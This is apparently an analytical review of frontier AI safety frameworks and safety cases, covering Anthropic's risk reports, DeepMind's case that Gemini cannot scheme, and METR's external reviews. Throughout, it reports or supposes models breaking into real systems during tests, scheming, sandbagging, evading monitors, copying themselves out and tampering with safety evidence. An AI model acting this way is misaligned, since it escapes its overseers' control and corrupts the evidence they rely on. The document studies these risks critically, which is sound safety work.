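| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that reason towards hidden aims | None in the framework; some in separate publications, including a case that its models cannot scheme | None about a particular model; the framework sets conditions for responding to dangerous capabilities |

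### What developers conclude from the selected risks

A framework that makes no claim about a particular model is not a partial safety argument, but it becomes part of one if the developer later calls a model safe because the model met the framework's conditions. A reviewer then has to check whether those conditions address every hazard that the word "safe" covers.

Anthropic's four risk ratings in February covered only the threats it had selected. It rated the risk from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", from automated research "very low", and from novel weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty. The strict view allows narrow claims like these, just as it allows a claim that a vehicle is acceptably safe with respect to fatal collisions.

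The summary of Anthropic's report then draws a broader conclusion. With these low ratings in mind, the company believes that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Let B be the benefits to society, K the expected harm from the four selected threats, and U the expected harm from everything else. The test is then:

B > K + U

The ratings concern K. Cyberattacks, fraud and other harms outside the four threats belong in U, and they damage society even if none is a global catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that other risks matter and says it deals with them elsewhere, but a reviewer would need an estimate of U, or a reason to think it is small compared with B, before accepting the broader conclusion.

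Evidence about a selected threat can also turn out to be weaker than it looked. Anthropic's February report lists classifiers among its protections. These are programs that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a large set of conversations bypassed them between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report and, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), retroactively took a less favourable view of the risk from known weapons. In February, a reviewer counting threats with evidence would have counted four out of four. At the time, the independent evaluator METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about one of the four,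 automated research.

The August report addresses completeness directly, at least for misalignment. It lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, from sabotaging safety research to copying itself out of the company, and claims that this threat modelling is sufficient. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that if a company lists eight dangers and prepares for each, its success against them is poor evidence about a ninth. It would be better evidence if someone else had chosen the eight and the company had not specially prepared for them. The objection is fair, and an independent search by outsiders, like the second team's search for the delivery vehicle's hazards, would help answer it.

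### A study of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher scored each area from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

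For risk identification, the median score was 16 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 32 per cent, while Anthropic scored 26 and Google DeepMind 22. The "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it matched the best score on every criterion, was 47 per cent. A company could therefore reach about three times the median by copying commitments that others have already made, but it would still score less than half of the maximum.

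Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they chose those and not others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10 per cent for justifying exclusions. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. On this evidence, the typical framework could miss less obvious risks because it includes little or no process for finding them.

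A framework's score measures how fully it describes certain practices, so a score of 16 per cent does not mean that it covers 16 per cent of the hazards. Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company could also do careful work without publishing it, or ignore the commitments it publishes. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper that shares an author with the study, and the researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework. The study also has small inconsistencies, such as giving OpenAI 39 per cent for governance in the discussion but 35 in the results table. None of this casts much doubt on the finding that every company scored close to zero on new risks.

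The study is also slightly out of date because it scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The 26 per cent therefore does not apply to version 3.4.

### Whether to search before choosing

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues for concentrating on a few hazards. Engineers use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) in aviation, rail and other industries. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, such as shutting a system down, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, do it wrongly, do it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why any of these might happen.

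Mylius tries this on an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. Mylius starts from 18 hazards and examines one, the agent sending data outside the company, finding several causes that a purely technical review could easily miss. Staff might delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure. The agent might persuade a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless. It might also store notes in ordinary files, so resetting its memory would not erase what it has learned.

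An earlier sketch of a safety case for the same scenario did not include all of these causes, but it was not meant to be exhaustive. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might find the same problems.

Mylius argues that a company that has already identified hazards with very high potential for damage should concentrate its safety work on preventing them instead of trying to cover everything. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the company having identified the right hazards. Mylius also observes that frontier developers describe workshops, expert discussions and forecasting but no systematic method for finding hazards. Without one, Mylius thinks, a safety case cannot provide high assurance that it has missed nothing significant. The advice to prioritise therefore applies best to a company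 that has already searched thoroughly, and the published frameworks do not show that any of them has.

Feakins and colleagues explain that in ordinary safety engineering, a team first defines the system and its setting, then identifies hazards, assesses and reduces their risks, decides what remaining risk to accept, and builds the safety argument from the results. They criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release and neglecting decisions made during its development.

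They also show why it is awkward to select hazards by the size of the catastrophe they could cause. Suppose a model pursues a badly specified goal, doing what its instructions reward instead of what its designers wanted. If this fault counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, it would be listed for a model that runs a power grid but not for one that answers customers' emails. The company might then miss the fault when it gave the second model a new job. A hazard log avoids this by recording the fault in both cases and rating its severity separately.

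The case study is a safety argument with the top-level claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It examines two hazardous events. In one, the model has capabilities that could help someone use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, called deceptive alignment, the model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument's diagram sets out controls and evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. Tracing a hazard through all three stages improves on testing a finished model.

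The two events are only examples of routes to catastrophe. But a developer who used the diagram as a template would produce a partial safety argument, because the top-level claim covers every catastrophe and the argument covers only those two events.

Feakins and colleagues think the field is well placed to keep hazard logs because developers already publish test results and system cards. These are useful raw material, but a system card describes a model at the time of release. If one card reports a problem and the next does not mention it, a reader cannot tell whether the developer fixed the problem or stopped looking. In a hazard log, the entry would stay open until someone recorded what had happened to the problem.

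### Whether the case for prioritising applies

A developer can rely on evidence about its largest hazards if it can put an upper bound on the risk from the others and compare the total risk with a limit. Frontier developers lack most of what they would need to do this. Stelling and colleagues found that no company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and that every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

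Readers can't add up verbal ratings such as "low" to estimate the total risk. If "low" means less than 1 chance in 100 a year, four low risks could add up to nearly 4 in 100, which is very high for a global catastrophe. If it means less than 1 in a million, the total is below 4 in a million. Two readers could therefore agree with every rating in Anthropic's report and still disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the total risk.

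#### Hazards that affect one another

Anthropic's four threats are closely connected. Automated research could speed up the development of models that are dangerous in other ways. Sabotage matters mainly because it makes other catastrophes more likely. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, and that sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would raise the first figure by half. The overall chance is then:

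0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 1.5% = 1.05%

That is a small increase, and a developer could easily include it in the total. The more serious problem is that sabotage could corrupt the evidence about every other threat. Anthropic recognises in its policy that models used inside an AI company might manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety, and it calls for very high standards of evidence once models do much of that analysis themselves. Until a developer can rule out such manipulation, the four ratings could all be wrong for the same reason.

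The February report lists inserting and exploiting security vulnerabilities among the ways a model might commit sabotage. So hacking skill matters to one of the four threats, even though the policy has no threshold for that skill.

#### Models that change between assessments

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which is frequent compared with other industries, but models can change a great deal between reports. The February report concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, and thezvi describes the improvement from that model to its successor, Mythos Preview, as equivalent to several ordinary releases. Anthropic's policy therefore requires extra analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment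 or automated research.

To save time, developers also judge new models by comparison with old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated a very low alignment risk. Like a bounding fault in the nuclear industry, Fable 5 is a good bound only if it is at least as dangerous as Opus 5 in every way that matters, and a model can be weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous skill. Any mistake in the old rating also carries over to the new model. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment across the company from "very low" to "low".

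The tests and thresholds change as well. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic was less confident in its August rating for automated research because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models now score too highly for the tests to show how capable they are. Anthropic (2026) records in its public version history that it revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. The new wording may well be better, but the February and August ratings are based on different versions of the threshold, so a reviewer cannot compare them directly.

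### What the law requires

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The laws differ in the range of risks they cover and how much outside checking they require.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. The Code covers the widest range of risks. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks lack such a search. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company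 looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to commission an audit.

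Because this definition includes cyberattacks, Anthropic has to address them even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them. It meets such legal duties through separate documents. This is legitimate, but a reviewer who reads only the policy and the Risk Reports will not see everything the company assesses.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers largely the same risks as California's law. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

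About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether the results were adequate. A company could pass such a review every year even if its framework omitted an important hazard. An auditor who also examined how the company chose which hazards to cover could find the omission.

### Harm during testing

The incidents of 2026 provide a test of these documents, because models from several developers broke into real computer systems outside the companies during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic disclosed four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google also confirmed similar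 break-ins, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

Anthropic's policy did not treat a model breaking into an outside company's website during a test as a hazard. From February 2026, the policy listed four threats, none of which was a cyberattack. The closest was misalignment, but that threshold concerned sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe, and breaking into a company's website falls far short of that. The policy required Risk Reports to cover the company's "models and actions", which is broad enough to include testing, but no threshold concerned the danger of running a test.

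OpenAI and Google DeepMind both listed cyberattacks as a hazard, and their models still reached real systems, so adding cyberattacks to the list would not have been enough. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards before release for models with high capability, but required them during development only for models at the most dangerous level. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A break-in during a test would usually fall outside the framework because it happened before release and did too little damage.

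This timing problem supports Feakins and colleagues' criticism of arguments about release. Even Mylius's careful example excludes testing done before deployment, which is reasonable for a demonstration but would leave out these incidents.

Anthropic cited the incidents as evidence when it raised its misalignment rating in August, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. That was sensible. None of the break-ins came close to a global catastrophe, so they do not show that a rating of "low" was wrong. They cast more doubt on the company's assurance that it would notice if its models misbehaved. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three of them, and Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

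Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If staff had read a random 1 per cent of the transcripts, they would have had about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of the break-ins. But if every run could reach the internet, checking the network connection in any one of them would have exposed the problem. A hazard log that covered testing could have listed "test environment connects to real systems", with that check as its control.

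## What outside reviewers found in frontier AI safety cases

Outside reviewers described a similar accident before the developers disclosed these break-ins. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) lists ways an AI model could cause severe harm from inside its developer's company. One begins with a badly configured test environment that gives the model unrestricted internet access. The safety case they reviewed claimed that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, but its argument did not cover such accidents.

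### The case that Gemini could not scheme

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It is very hard to prove that a model has no such aims, so they argued instead that Gemini lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by pursuing them. As Barrett and colleagues set it out, the argument has two premises:

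- A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to make use of that knowledge.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. To support the first, Phuong and colleagues cited other researchers on situational awareness and compared models with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. To support the second, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini was not capable enough. They also listed objections to their own argument, such as that models act faster than people. They expected the safety case to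 hold for the model's immediate successors for four months.

The reviewers credited the case's authors with stating a clear claim, designing thoughtful tests and releasing those tests for others to use. They also thought the authors were more open about the structure of their argument and some of its weaknesses than is usual in public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

### How the reviewers worked

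Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in all. Some of them had never worked on safety cases before. They had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the top-level claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end.

The team used Assurance 2.0, whose co-creator, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote the review. The review is therefore better evidence about DeepMind's case than about whether Assurance 2.0 is the best way to review safety cases. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to find faults but doesn't show how serious each one is.

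### A claim wider than its argument

The top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly argues for a narrower claim, that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming while the company uses it internally. A misaligned model doesn't have to scheme; it might, for instance, openly pursue a badly specified goal.

The reviewers understood that the broad wording was intentional. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This is a reasonable structure for an argument, but it makes the broad claim depend heavily on oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they could shut the model down.

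The reviewers also could not tell whether the case was meant to cover other hazards, such as harm from honest mistakes or someone misusing a model that was also scheming. DeepMind's framework treated misuse, automated AI research and misalignment as separate categories, and the case appeared to address only misalignment.

Other terms in the claim made its scope harder to judge. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Gmail.

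The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments that address the other routes to harm. A narrower version might read: "Gemini 2.5 Pro, used by Google DeepMind's research staff under the oversight described here, cannot cause losses above $1 billion by scheming before 30 September." DeepMind would still have to support this claim, but readers could tell what the claim leaves out.

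### Routes to harm that need no scheming

The reviewers drew up their own list of routes to severe harm and compared it with DeepMind's to test whether DeepMind had considered enough hazards. DeepMind had described three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or people's decisions. The reviewers found four broad routes, two of which do not depend on the model being misaligned.

| Route | Does the model have to be misaligned? | Does it need stealth? |
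|---|---|---|
| The model weakens safety systems, and a later model exploits the gaps | Yes | Generally not |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own safety systems | No | No |
| The model carries out an attack itself | Yes | Less than DeepMind assumed |
| An employee mistakenly gives the model too much access | Not necessarily | No, but it would help |

DeepMind's argument is weaker for the third route because DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, and the software around a model can supply part of what the model lacks. The model can learn about its surroundings from stored notes and documents, and a series of actions that each look harmless can add up to an attack.

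The reviewers also objected to the rule that a model need only lack either stealth or situational awareness. They recommended that DeepMind show a model lacks both if it could cause severe harm with only one of them. This change would not close the whole gap, because a model with neither ability could still cause harm where an employee's mistake is enough. Better tests of the two abilities would not help in those cases.

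In one example of such a mistake, a coding agent changes the settings of a cloud service, a colleague approves the change, and the service later fails for hospitals and airlines. The reviewers called this moderately plausible without extra safeguards. They based that rating on discussion and analysis and had no data on how often such mistakes happen, so it shows that the argument had a gap but not how much risk the gap posed.

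#### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The comparison with employees assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found cases where employees caused such harm without needing stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, this cost the UK economy alone up to £2.3 billion. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

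CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, whereas its argument was about deliberate sabotage. This would help defend a claim about scheming, but not the broader claim that the model could not cause severe harm. Even for scheming, the defence is only partial, because a model could deliberately submit a change that looks like an honest mistake. The reviewers mention a closer comparison, Société Générale, only in an appendix. The French bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a junior trader hid unauthorised positions. It is debatable whether that took "top human-level" stealth, partly because DeepMind did not define the term precisely.

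### How the reviewers graded the evidence

For each claim C and piece of evidence E, the reviewers asked whether E would be more likely if C were true than if it were false. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(E given C) / P(E given not C)

They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing numbers, because the probabilities would be subjective and the tests overlapped.

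The reviewers found similar results for stealth and situational awareness. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that, on DeepMind's tasks, Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth or the particular kind of situational awareness the tests measured. They found only weak support for the broader claims that it lacks the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in real use.

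The grade was lower partly because the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks situational awareness by 2¹¹, or 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8.

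The stealth tests were more varied, but the reviewers found only two of the five informative. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. In a third test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time, which is slight evidence against the claim that they lack stealth.

A model might also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. Sandbagging could affect both sets of tests, so the two halves of the second premise are less independent than they look.

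The reviewers declined to state their overall confidence in the case because it had not passed Assurance 2.0's logical check and some known objections remained unanswered. The two people who graded the evidence valued the exercise because it made them examine the tests from several angles, but they did not find the grades directly useful.

### Arguing the opposite case

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. It sets out claims and evidence against a step that the conclusion depends on, and it does not have to show that the system is dangerous. This makes it more useful than a loose list of complaints, because the developer can see what they would have to answer.

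The reviewers argued that the tests could not establish that Gemini lacked the two abilities, that human oversight was less reliable than DeepMind assumed, and that testing a model is not enough without assurance about the company that builds it. For example, even a sound test result may not apply after an update, and a model used inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it.

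The outside reviewers' critique of oversight is the most relevant to partial coverage, because DeepMind relied on oversight for harms outside scheming. They warn, for example, that models may produce more work than people can check, and that people may come to trust the models too much.

Part of the counter-case about testing is harder to use, because it does not help a developer find the gaps in a particular safety case. The reviewers observe that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this by testing behaviour alone. If that standard applies, and it may be the right one, any safety case for a frontier model that relied entirely on such tests would fail, however many hazards it covered.

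### Whether the case was meant to support a release

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on release, and they judged it by the standard for a case that supports such a decision. That standard would be unfair to a paper written only as research, and the evidence about DeepMind's purpose is mixed. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public document about the model, cites the safety case and states that an experimental version did not reach DeepMind's alert threshold. But DeepMind's later framework calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory.

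If the case was only research, several of the reviewers' criticisms are much weaker, because a researcher trying out a new kind of argument doesn't need a complete hazard log or a formal limit on risk. The reviewers attribute the shortcomings to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular. The finding about scope applies either way, because a research paper's conclusion should also match its argument. The published review does not include a reply from DeepMind.

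Others may also want to rely on the case later. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They treated DeepMind's case as a possible component of the company's own safety case. A real customer that did this and took the broad claim at face value would have the same gap in its own case.

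### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has had much more access to the developer it reviews. It grades each major claim separately for the information provided and the quality of the reasoning, then states whether it agrees. It calls a disagreement "critical" if it would probably change the report's main conclusion.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 might help cause a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. METR also assessed the inference that the total risk from sabotage is low because each of the nine adds little risk. It graded this inference as sufficient but gave no reasons. The inference would be weaker if the list were incomplete.

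Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed eight routes and left out the earlier entry for leaks that sabotage the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gave the same step the same grade and did not comment on the shorter list. Grading this step separately is good practice, but these grades don't show why either list should be complete.

METR found narrower gaps in coverage. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to models used inside the company, so it had not considered whether misalignment could spread between copies of the model outside the company and then reach those inside. It had also dropped the assumption, stated in 2025, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. METR thought that if this assumption were false, the case against sabotage at other developers would be substantially weaker.

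The clearest example of partial coverage is the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low, but it gave evidence only about AI research. It called AI research an "early proxy" because models would probably automate it before other dangerous fields. If so, a model that can't yet automate AI research can't automate the others either, much as a bounding fault represents less severe ones. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) described this as likely but called for an explicit argument. The reviewers did not investigate it deeply because they lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons.

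They also pointed out that models could dramatically speed up AI research without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Five initially gave answers that implied a more capable model, and Anthropic followed up with all five. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model had reached the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of them had never directly answered the question. The lowest estimate respondents could choose was "<50% chance", so even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence that the risk was very low.

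METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of outside evidence. METR's tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Public use is fairly good evidence about an ability that many people would try to exploit and report, but much weaker evidence about covert sabotage, which a successful model would hide.

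| Review | What the reviewers saw | Time | View of the developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public documents and one clarification | 3 months, part-time | Not justified by the case |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and calls with staff | About 10 weeks | Agreed |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions | 3 weeks | Agreed |
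| METR on automated research, February 2026 | Survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results | About 7 weeks | Agreed, because of outside evidence |

Barrett and colleagues asked whether the published argument justified its claim. METR also asked whether the claim was true, and it could use any evidence it had. The different views in the last column therefore do not mean that Anthropic's reports were better than DeepMind's case.

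Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's reviews. Its changes to the 2025 report reduced METR's list of significant issues from six to three and its list of minor issues from 17 to nine. After Anthropic revised the report on Opus 4.6, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. But the models were already in public use, so the reviews came too late to inform the original decisions to release them.

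### The access and time that reviewers need

A reviewer can quickly find a mismatch between a claim and its argument without inside access. Barrett's team saw on first reading that DeepMind's case was incomplete, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted the problems more easily. If the team had been working closely with DeepMind, it could have returned the case early and asked for what was missing. Instead, the team spent much of its time on work that a developer would normally supply, such as describing the whole system and analysing how it could cause harm.

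Reviewers need inside access to find out whether the evidence supports even the part of the claim that it appears to cover. In 2025, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the published version.

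Reviewers with inside access still cannot verify everything. In 2025, METR interviewed one employee to check Anthropic's answers, but it could not directly verify the company's estimates of the computing power used in training. Anthropic could also veto publication of several of these reviews. METR reported no vetoes or changes to its conclusions, but it wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive information but not block a review.

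Reviewers' access still varies from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report using only the company's internal version, and described their review as relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Five days before they published the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

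METR also had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high, so this disagreement matters even though both rated the current risk as low.

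Giving reviewers more access can leave the public less able to check their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to omit, but readers have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

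Developers also largely decide which parts of their reports outsiders examine. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. A review of one section can't test a conclusion that rests on all of them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, can demand an outside review of its risk reports. The Next Web reports that the trust had not done so for the August report.
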